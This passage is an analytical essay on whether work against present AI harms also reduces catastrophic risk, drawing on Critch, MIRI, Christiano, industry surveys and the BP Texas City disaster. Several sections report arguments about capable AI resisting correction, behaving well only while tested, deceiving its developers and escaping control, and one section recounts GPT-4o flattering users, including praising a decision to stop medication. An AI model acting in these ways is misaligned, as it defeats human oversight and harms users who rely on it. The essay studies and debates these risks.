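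Kasirzadeh proposes different safeguards for accumulative and decisive existential risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch for harms building up across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she wants central, international control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Her proposal therefore implies that ethics work would leave a large part of the problem untouched. A sudden catastrophe could happen without any prior build-up of harms, and a superintelligence able to overpower a fractured society might also be able to overpower a fair one.

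### Power, haste and weak oversight

The argument from common causes holds only if the same conditions produce both present harms and catastrophes, and if ethics work changes those conditions as well as treating their results. Cigarettes, for example, cause both lung cancer and house fires. Persuading people to stop smoking reduces both, but fitting smoke alarms does not reduce lung cancer.

The claim that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes is fairly convincing. A company that rushes a lending model to market may not discover that it rejects creditworthy people, just as a laboratory that rushes out a much more capable system may not discover that it resists correction. In both cases, the decision-makers benefit from speed, others bear much of the harm, and no outsider has the authority to delay the release.

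Even if present harms and catastrophic risks share a cause, such as haste in developing AI, only some kinds of ethics work address it. An engineer who adjusts a lending model until it treats two groups acceptably helps the bank's customers but leaves AI laboratories in as much of a hurry as before. A law requiring independent tests before anyone releases an AI system that could do serious harm would act on the haste itself, as would protection for employees who report that their company has skipped its safety checks. Much of the technical work on fairness is like the lending example, while work on accountability is more likely to address the cause.

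Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see present and long-term problems with AI as disconnected. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (2022), examined what solving present problems would require. For instance, making a recommendation system serve its users well means working out what they truly want, which can differ from what they seem to want. Casper found it hard to imagine solving such problems without producing tools and rules that would also help when the stakes were higher. He added that people working on present harms and people working on existential safety should be allies because they have so many "common adversaries".

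One reader of Casper's post thought it would be surprising if the reasons for prioritizing long-term safety were also reasons for prioritizing present problems. Another accepted most of what he said but pointed out that some questions, such as how to detect an AI that deceives its developers, arise mainly with more advanced systems. Casper agreed that existential safety has some unique problems and said he had meant only that the two areas overlap.

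The argument also has a technical version. In their review of AI safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the papers that directly discuss AI as a threat to human existence. Larger groups deal with badly specified requirements, poor monitoring and deliberate attacks on models. They see these as continuous with the problems that engineers have long studied in aircraft and nuclear power. For example, a badly specified goal that is only a nuisance in a film recommender could be fatal in a system that controls weapons.

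That is good evidence that the fields share subject matter, but weaker evidence that progress on ordinary failures prevents catastrophic ones. If Critch was right that companies use robustness research to release products sooner, work on a shared technical problem could leave companies rushing as much as before.

### Making society more resilient

Some policies may be worth adopting however AI develops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for such policies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and remain under human control. On this view, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and concentrated power matter far more than a machine takeover, because these harms arise when people use AI for their own ends.

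They acknowledge that this emphasis resembles Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, with two differences. Her scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile groups, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms, however serious, are unlikely to be existential, so one can accept the case for resilience without believing that present harms will end in catastrophe.

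Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as society's capacity to deal with harm. They divide the policies into four groups and recommend the first three regardless of how AI develops. The first protects the foundations of democracy, including the press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by requiring transparency from companies and bringing more technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents.

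The fourth group of remedies includes encouraging competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators. Concentrated power may be a common cause of many harms, and these measures would stop a few companies from gaining too much of it. But as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, the same measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, since controlling it could require keeping the technology in very few hands. Dispersing power could therefore reduce one catastrophic risk and increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously adopt such measures for now and be ready to change course.

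In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They say governments should use that time to strengthen likely targets, for example by paying experts to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that an attacker who has learned how to make a pathogen cannot easily get the materials.

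Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have long searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so the tools ended up improving security. But during the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that many poorly defended systems are at real risk from AI, and that the American government has done little to make society more resilient. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the federal government handles badly.

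How far this supports near-term AI ethics depends on the measure. Company transparency and whistleblower protection are forms of accountability work, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says its two authors should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophic ones. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, addresses catastrophic risk and would not help someone whom a lending model had wrongly rejected. A country could become much more resilient to pandemics without its AI systems becoming any fairer, and the reverse is also possible.

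### Present harms as a priority in themselves

Loi and colleagues would give present harms priority on the basis of rights, even if fixing them did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They object to calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because the result will always outweigh any present injustice. In their view, no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh human dignity. If a welfare agency's algorithm violates someone's rights, the agency has to stop the violation, whatever else it might have done with the money. They say that they take long-term risks seriously too, but they reject AGI as the sole focus of concern, partly because they think it draws attention away from harms that are already happening.

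Two of the best-known researchers on present harms are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems performed much worse on black women than on white men. Kasirzadeh recounts a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite a 2023 essay by Bender as an example of researchers questioning what the AI safety community contributes.

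The rights-based position does not depend on any effect on catastrophic risk, and it is not evidence of one. A wrongful arrest is a serious injustice even if preventing it does not change the chance of extinction. The position also does not settle how much effort should go into preventing catastrophe. The objection to counting future generations does not apply to concern for people alive now. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion of them equals 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues would distrust the 1%, since nobody can measure it the way an auditor can count unfair refusals. But extinction would also violate the rights of everyone it killed, so a theory that puts rights first still gives a reason to try to prevent it.

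## The view that catastrophic risk needs separate work

A society could make its AI fair, private and accountable and still lose control of it. Researchers who stress this possibility think the largest risks have separate causes that work on present harms mostly doesn't address. Some claim only that near-term ethics work is insufficient, because much of the catastrophic risk would remain even if the work succeeded completely. Others claim that some of this work does harm, by speeding up the release of dangerous systems or by convincing people that those systems are safe. The second claim is much stronger and needs its own evidence. Critch, for example, thinks ethics work is insufficient but still rated research on fairness and accountability as helpful.

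### Systems more capable than their overseers

An auditor can check a lending model because she understands lending and because the model behaves the same whether or not she is watching. Both conditions may fail for an AI system more capable than the people overseeing it. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this could be fatal. MIRI is a non-profit that has studied the alignment of very capable AI for two decades.

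Like Häggström, MIRI expects a very capable system with the wrong goal to resist correction. It adds that companies want AI to have the persistence that such resistance would require, because AI has to get around obstacles to complete long projects. The chess program Stockfish shows this persistence on a small scale, changing its plan whenever an opponent interferes but always playing to win.

That would matter less if developers could choose the system's goal, but they have no way to write one in. They adjust a network until its outputs score well, and many internal goals could produce the same outputs. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food.

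Developers may not be able to notice and correct a wrong goal. One of their main methods is to have people rate a system's answers, but raters cannot judge a plan whose consequences they do not understand. Testing can also miss a wrong goal, because a capable system that had one would have reason to behave well until it had a real chance to take control. Its developers might not get a second try. MIRI compares such testing to finding out whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. MIRI also does not expect inspection of the system's internal workings to solve the problem. The planning ability that would make the system dangerous also makes it useful, so there is no separate "bad" part to remove.

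Measures against present harms do little to reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds equal approval rates learns nothing about what a system would do if it controlled a power grid. Privacy law restricts information about individuals, which a dangerous system might not need. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone than one that would only bankrupt it.

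MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. The argument does not justify that much confidence, because it gives good reasons to think that developers cannot be sure what goal they have instilled but does not show that the goal will almost always be lethal. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on Critch's November 2020 post, estimated a 10% risk of an existential failure of alignment if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it. He thought the risk was that low mainly because companies already had strong incentives to avoid such failures. The claim that near-term ethics work is not enough holds at either figure, since even a 10% risk is very large and fairer lending models would not reduce it.

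MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers to solve, and it wants governments to halt progress towards superhuman AI in the meantime, so its argument does not support simply moving money from fairness research to alignment research. To enforce a halt, governments would have to identify the developers, track the hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Officials who had already spent years regulating AI companies might help with this, though a fairness algorithm would not.

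Paul Christiano made a more modest case for alignment in his comments on Critch's post. He argued that AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Better control over what the systems try to do would make this less likely. This argument requires only that developers might otherwise lack the necessary control and release their systems anyway, not that the chance of extinction is 90%. Another commenter, Nisan, thought developers might well release such systems, because a product can pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits without being aligned well enough to be safe for the world.

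### What aligned systems could do together

Critch agreed that catastrophic risk needs separate work but wanted most of that work to address multi-stakeholder problems. He gave research on learning people's preferences, a central part of alignment, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety.

In the interview, Critch had predicted that companies would sell obedient AI widely. In the post, he added that the public and politicians would resent companies that hoarded it, and described how selling it widely could lead to disaster. In his scenario, as the systems spread, the economy becomes too complicated for people to follow or hold to account. Events happen so quickly that only other algorithms can monitor the algorithms' combined behavior. Critch did not think existing laws could keep such an economy stable.

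Making AI systems obey their owners is not enough to prevent harm. Suppose ten companies fish the same waters, and each acquires an AI system that does exactly what the company wants, which is to catch more fish. The fish stock collapses sooner than it would have without AI.

Christiano thought aligned AI would also help people handle such problems. Individuals, firms and governments could all use it, and systems representing different people could deal with one another through markets and democratic institutions. They could help negotiate and draft agreements, such as a fishing quota. If the economy became hard to understand, an AI system that served its user well could explain it. Critch replied that serving each user better does not automatically make society safer. In the fishing example, each company would still gain by cheating on the quota if the others kept to it. But if AI made cheating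 easy to detect, that would support Christiano's view.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who also commented on the post, suggested a way to compare these priorities. If AI capabilities advance faster than the ability to align even one system with one user, the future may contain almost nothing that people value. If single-user alignment keeps up but nobody works out how to align AI with society, a small group may take absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. A good outcome requires progress on both. Which one deserves more effort depends on how hard each is, how much of it will happen anyway, and whether one has to come first.

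Near-term ethics matters more if Critch is right than if MIRI is. Critch came to think that AI systems had to be transparent and visibly fair to fit safely into society, whereas in MIRI's argument fairness plays no role in controlling a superhuman system. But Critch did not think existing fairness research was enough. He scored it 6, below the 7 he gave computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a group decision.

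### Whether governance has to wait for research

Critch's case for fairness, interpretability and accountability research rested partly on the idea that legislators will not demand what engineers cannot yet do. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, liked this as a guiding principle but drew different conclusions from it. In a comment on Critch's post, he pointed out that a company with a new diagnostic device has to document every step of its development and testing. A regulator can audit the documents and keep the device off the market if the process was not good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to companies that build powerful AI without anyone having to invent anything first.

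Holtman therefore ranked research on interpretability, fairness and accountability lower for existential safety. He ranked corrigibility higher because he saw no substitute for it. A corrigible AI system does not resist when people correct it or shut it down.

Legislation since then partly supports him, because California passed SB 53 without waiting for an explanation of how the models work. But an audit of documents can show what a company did without showing that its product is safe. A medical device regulator can also look at patients' outcomes in trials. If MIRI is right that a capable AI system might behave well only while people are testing it, an auditor would need better technical tools in addition to better documents.

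Shah thought that ethics might need alignment research more than alignment research needs ethics. The public usually demands that AI have a property, such as fairness, that nobody can define precisely. Developers could collect examples of fair and unfair behaviour, train a system to prefer the fair kind, and then check that it still does so in unfamiliar situations. These steps draw on work in alignment and robustness, the two areas that Critch had scored lowest.

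### When better research only brings the release date forward

The best-developed argument that safety research can do harm comes from the exchange between Critch and Christiano over when companies release their products. The argument was about robustness, and Critch extended it to alignment. He assumed that a company releases a product once it is reliable enough. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough.

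Suppose a company scores both qualities out of 100. Both start at 40 and rise by 5 points a month. New research then doubles progress on reliability to 10 points a month. The table shows what the company releases with and without the research. The last row adds a rule, which neither man discussed, that the company must match a rival's launch date.

| The company releases its system when | Without the new research | With the new research |
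|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 70 (Critch) | Month 6, reliability 70 | Month 3, reliability 70 |
| reliability plus speed reaches 140 (Christiano) | Month 6, reliability 70, speed 70 | Month 4, reliability 80, speed 60 |
| its rival does, in month 6 | Month 6, reliability 70 | Month 6, reliability 100 |

Under Critch's assumption, the research gives society three months less to prepare and doesn't make the product safer. The product is safer under Christiano's assumption but still comes out two months early, so the research has a drawback as well as a benefit.

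Which of these is larger depends on how much the lost time matters. Suppose the product has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe at a reliability of 70 and a 2% chance at 80, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 percentage points. The research then raises the total risk from 3% to 3.6% on Critch's assumption and lowers it to 2.4% on Christiano's. If each lost month added more than 0.5 percentage points, the research would raise the total risk on Christiano's assumption too.

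Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real product release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. That is plausible for a self-driving car, since a few fatal crashes could end the business. It is less plausible for chatbots, which still regularly stated falsehoods when companies sold them to millions of people. Critch also said he was not telling people to be afraid of robustness research. He thought its direct benefit to humanity's long-term prospects was small, but he did not claim that it does damage.

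The required level of reliability can also change. Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques might help people demand that companies stop releasing products that do things nobody wants. This applies Critch's argument about governance to alignment. In the example above, a regulator who learned that a reliability of 80 was achievable could require it. The company would then reach the standard in month 4 with the new research, but not until month 8 without it. The research would therefore make a stricter rule practical as well as bringing the release forward.

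### Which kinds of ethics work could speed things up

For fairness, the answer depends on whether unfairness is delaying the product. Suppose the law forbids a gap of more than 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and a bank's new model has a gap of 12. A better fairness method lets the bank use the model sooner, but the bank has no legal reason to narrow the gap below 5. This resembles Critch's fixed level of reliability. Without such a law, the bank might weigh fairness against accuracy and cost, as in Christiano's version, and a cheaper method would give it a fairer model.

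Using a lending model a few months earlier adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, because a lending model won't destroy civilisation. Earlier release is a more serious concern for general-purpose AI. A company might hold back a powerful chatbot because it insults some groups of customers. Fixing that fault would let the company release a system with many more dangerous abilities than a lending model has.

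The objection applies most clearly to interpretability, which Critch himself expected to speed up product development. Interpretability tools could also help a regulator find a reason to stop a release, but only if it has access to them. Tools that only the company can use are therefore more likely to shorten the time available than tools that outsiders can also use.

Company transparency and accountability are different, because publishing a risk assessment does not help anyone build a more powerful model. Publishing one takes staff time and may expose a poor safety plan, and liability makes a premature release more expensive. If these measures increase catastrophic risk, they must do so in some other way.

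### Bad rules and captured regulators

Demands for governance and accountability may lead to bad rules. Daniel Filan objected that Critch's post seemed to treat such demands as good in general, when many would be unjust and do little for existential safety. An industry can capture its regulator and get rules that are lenient on established companies and strict on newcomers. People who know little about an activity may also regulate it without caring whether they prevent its legitimate uses. Filan expected most readers to see this fault in either the abortion laws of many conservative American states or the gun laws of many liberal ones.

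An audit requirement for lending models shows how regulatory capture might work. If each audit costs $5 million, a large vendor can easily afford it but a company with ten employees cannot. The large vendor might therefore support the law and then help write the standard. If capture left fewer companies at the frontier of AI, catastrophic risk could rise or fall. Those companies would be easier to monitor and might race less, but they would also hold more power.

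Filan was also unconvinced by Critch's praise for the EU's data protection law, which Critch said gave humanity, at least in Europe, a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan replied that the EU is not the same as the people of Europe. In his view, a company's board makes it serve some interests of some people, and EU regulation makes it serve other interests of other people, so one has to ask whether the change is an improvement. He did think that existential safety would probably benefit if more people could make demands on AI companies, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased than employees about how dangerous a company's technology is. But he cared more about how governance is structured than about how many people take part.

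Critch replied that he valued fairness because people fight less when things are fairer, not merely because people were demanding it. He was not much bothered that researchers had yet to settle on what he considered the best definition, because it mattered far more that they were thinking about fairness at all. He agreed with Filan that researchers should support only demands that are actually legitimate.

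That concession weakens any argument that counts new AI laws as progress in themselves. A law that protects established companies from competition might give officials useful experience, but it might also give those companies more influence over the next law.

### False security

Ethics work could also increase the risk by making people overconfident. Critch and Krueger worried that safety techniques that fail on stronger systems could have this effect, but they did not conclude that researchers should abandon present problems. They considered solutions that keep working on stronger systems valuable for existential safety, and thought that finding out which ones will was an important research topic.

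MIRI describes two ways this could happen. If developers reject every version of a model whose internal reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning they can no longer detect. And the first systems that try to deceive their developers will probably do it badly, so observers may decide that AI deception is nothing to worry about.

A measure that works well can also falsely reassure people who take it as evidence about something else. A company might report fewer biased decisions and privacy complaints every year, and its directors might conclude that its most powerful systems were under control. Something similar happened in the oil industry.

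### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*. Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The federal Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators restarting a tower pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack with an unsafe 1950s design and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire, probably because of an idling truck.

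Refineries have personal hazards, such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time, and process hazards, such as leaks and excessive pressure, which can kill many people at once. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had greatly improved personal safety but had wrongly taken the falling injury rate as a sign that process hazards were also under control. The panel was instructed not to duplicate the search for the causes of the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, so its findings describe how BP managed safety in general.

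The CSB connected the same mistake to the disaster. BP had misjudged the danger because Texas City's injury rate was very low, and managers aimed their safety campaigns and rewards at improving such figures. BP's formula also counted a death the same as any other recorded injury. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had investigated eight serious earlier incidents in which the stack released flammable material. The federal workplace safety regulator concentrated on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to rarer catastrophic accidents.

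At Texas City, success against everyday harms hid a much larger danger from both BP and its regulator. The case also raises a doubt about Holtman's proposal, because the CSB found that staff there often completed safety paperwork for requirements they had not met. But the misread injury rate was only one of several causes. BP was also cutting costs, and its operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

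The comparison with AI has other limits. BP used the word "safety" for both problems and measured both with one figure. Fairness researchers do not usually present their results as evidence about extinction, so executives, legislators or the public would have to make that mistake. Preventing falls also does little to stop a tower from overfilling, whereas some accountability work, such as protecting whistleblowers, could help with both present and catastrophic harms.

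The oil industry was also able to correct its mistake. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that a 2010 industry standard introduced separate indicators for process safety. The people who wrote the standard already understood how refineries explode and could learn from past accidents. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of a superhuman AI system, and people might not get a chance to learn from the first case.

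Unlike a refinery, an AI system might behave better when it is being inspected, so even separate measurements of catastrophic risk could make the system look safer than it is.

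## Whether companies profit from fairness, privacy and transparency

In 2020, Critch expected fairness, transparency and accountability to become profitable by about 2030, and six of those ten years have passed. Whether a company profits from preventing a harm depends largely on how much of the harm its owners would otherwise pay for, and they would pay for very little of a catastrophe.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

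Suppose an AI company's systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safety measure that cost $300 million a year and halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year and the owners' by $50 million. Society would gain from the measure, but the owners would be $250 million a year worse off if they paid for it.

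The gap narrows as companies grow, since the owners of a company worth $1 trillion could lose as much as the disaster cost everyone else. But if the disaster did $100 trillion of harm, even they would bear only 1% of it. Executives and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they would weigh only their own lives against their gains, not the lives of the other eight billion people.

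By contrast, a company can have almost as much reason to prevent a privacy breach as its customers do. Suppose a breach would do $200 million of harm to a software company's customers. The company would pay them $60 million in compensation and lose another $100 million in profit as some of them left. Its owners would lose $160 million, equal to 80% of the harm, compared with 10% in the first example. Employees might also resign and journalists would write about the breach, which would add to the loss.

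Market pressure works only if the people harmed find out and can take their money elsewhere. An applicant whom a lending model wrongly rejects may never learn that the model was at fault. The model's vendor also sells to the bank, not to her. The bank will soon complain to the vendor about predictions that lose it money but may never notice the unfair ones, so the harm from unfairness is partly an externality.

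### What companies that use AI are working on

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. Business leaders reported which AI risks their organisations were actively working to reduce.

| Risk | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 53% | 61% |
| Failure to comply with regulations | 50% | 53% |
| Loss of privacy | 46% | 44% |
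| Lack of explainability | 26% | 23% |
| Unfairness | 29% | 22% |

An inaccurate model or a stolen database directly harms the company that uses the AI, and many more companies were working on those risks in 2025. Unfairness mostly harms other people, and companies' attention to it fell more than for any other risk in the survey. Only 30% of respondents considered it relevant to their organisation.

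Two years of answers are weak evidence of a trend, and the survey excluded China. Part of the fall may also be political, since many American companies cut back in 2025 on work that resembled a diversity programme. But if political change can reduce fairness work this quickly, companies were probably not making much money from that work.

Among respondents, 28% said their responsible AI policies had improved business outcomes, such as revenue (up from 21% a year earlier), and 30% said the policies had increased customer trust. These policies cover accuracy and security as well as fairness, so the figures do not show that fairness itself is profitable. The policies helped bring products to market faster according to 19% of respondents, while 16% said they had slowed products down. The difference is small, but it fits Critch's expectation that solving a product's problems leads to an earlier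 release.

Companies' budgets for this work are modest. Stanford HAI reports that among companies with revenues of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. $25 million is less than 0.1% of $30 billion.

Companies have had more commercial reason to protect privacy than fairness, at least for customers with bargaining power. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data unless they agree, since few companies would otherwise give a chatbot their contracts and source code. But it trains on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they change a setting. People whose old forum posts ended up in the training data are not customers, so the company loses no sales by ignoring their privacy.

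### Whether openness sells

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of foundation models, which are large models with many uses, on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data, its energy use and the results of its risk tests. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began the series, partly to encourage developers to share more.

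| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used reports that companies submitted at the researchers' request, and many companies published information they had previously kept private. The next edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each.

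Some companies, however, became more secretive. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though the stricter indicators may account for some of the decline.

There is evidence of a market for openness among business customers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Most people who use a free chatbot never ask where the training data came from, but a bank that builds its lending product on another company's model has good reason to ask, because it may be held responsible for the result.

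The best-known developers have less to gain. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to earn a high one. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least.

Only some of the missing information is relevant to catastrophic risk. Outsiders can learn little from a developer's energy use about whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The risk tests are more relevant, and companies tend to publish their results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

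### The market for interpretability

Critch's forecast about transparency was about interpretability, and in 2020 he saw no large technology company hiring for it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since built interpretability teams. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a commercial case for interpretability in an April 2025 essay. He wrote that companies cannot use AI for some decisions unless they can explain them, such as decisions in mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into an advantage over its competitors.

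The prediction about hiring has therefore come true early. It is less clear that customers are paying for the results. Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors expect rather than what customers spend, and the McKinsey survey found slightly fewer companies working on explainability in 2025 than in 2024. Developers have also sold one generation of models after another, each far more capable than the last, without being able to explain how the models reach most of their answers. This poor understanding has not held up new products, although Critch expected it to.

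### What happened to the ethics teams

A company that expected ethics work to make money would presumably keep the people who do it. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people at its peak. The news site Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team that senior management was pushing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

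Companies also disbanded teams that worked on catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

Closing a team does not always end its work. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and reported in 2024 that it had more than 400 people working on responsible AI. An ethics specialist who sits with product engineers may also have more influence than one in a separate department. Among companies that use AI, the share with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The share that put their risk and compliance departments in charge of AI governance rose from 13% to 19%. Those departments exist largely to keep a company out of legal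 trouble, so their growing role is better evidence of legal pressure than of profit.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

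Commercial motives help explain both the fault and its correction. OpenAI wanted a model that people enjoyed using, and people enjoy praise. It then faced public ridicule and the risk that customers would stop trusting the product. Critch relied on this kind of pressure, which here helped bring about a correction in less than a week.

The correction worked partly because the flattery was crude. A model that flattered people more subtly might please them for years without anyone complaining. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company gave paying customers the old model back. The correction also worked because OpenAI could withdraw the update, which would not undo the harm if a chatbot had already helped someone make a pathogen.

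Some harm that chatbots do to users is irreversible too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots made by OpenAI, Google and others encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued it in 2025.

Companies are more willing to accept responsibility when it helps them make a sale. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered to cover certain business customers' legal costs if those customers are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. Fear of such lawsuits had put some buyers off, so the companies had a commercial reason to make the offer. But people harmed by a model who aren't covered customers still have to go to court, and that kind of accountability costs developers money.

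### A 2020 forecast for 2030

Two months before Critch's interview, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 602 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists whether, by 2030, most AI systems used by organisations would employ ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good". *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, which Pew published in June 2021, reports that 68 per cent said no.

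Some of the other 32% may not have been optimists, since Elon University's *Survey XII* (2021) describes them as people who "expect or at least hope" that it will happen. The respondents were also not a random sample of experts, so the percentages apply only to them.

Their question set a stricter standard than Critch's forecast. A bank that made its model fairer to win customers would support his forecast, even if it had no interest in the public good. The 68% and Critch could therefore both be right. They disagreed mainly about the profit motive. Critch expected it to bring ethics work into companies, whereas many respondents named it as the thing most likely to keep ethics out.

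With four years left before the deadline, the evidence so far favors the pessimists on fairness, which companies are working on less than they did in 2024. Critch was more accurate about privacy, which companies can sell to other businesses, though he thought of it mainly as a legal matter. Company transparency and accountability also have a limited market, made up of customers who might otherwise be blamed for a model's faults. Interpretability attracts investment but hasn't yet been shown to make money.

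Mike Godwin, a former general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, told Pew Research Center that falling costs would lead companies to release AI before they had safeguards in place. He thought some public abuse would then prompt a patchwork of limits on particular uses, leaving everything else unrestricted. The flattering chatbot and the lawsuits over suicides fit his prediction better than they fit the idea that ethics is steadily becoming more valuable.

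### How the same companies handle present and catastrophic harms

If incentives matter as much as the $1 trillion example implies, developers should handle present harms better than catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute grades them on both. For the July 2026 grades, seven outside experts assessed nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. The grade for current harms reflects safety benchmark scores, user privacy protections, military use and the handling of serious incidents, among other things. The grade for existential safety covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its support for safety research.

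| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms, and seven of the nine did worse. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on existential safety, though their grades for current harms are close to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer can therefore make a moderate effort on present harms without it leading to serious work on catastrophic ones.

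The gap may exaggerate the difference in effort. Nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI system, so even a company that tried hard might get a poor grade, whereas companies can achieve good scores on existing benchmarks. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and its panel included David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the ARCHES report. One reviewer called the grade for current harms "not a fully representative assessment", and it depends partly on tests of whether models resist misuse, which are also relevant to catastrophes.

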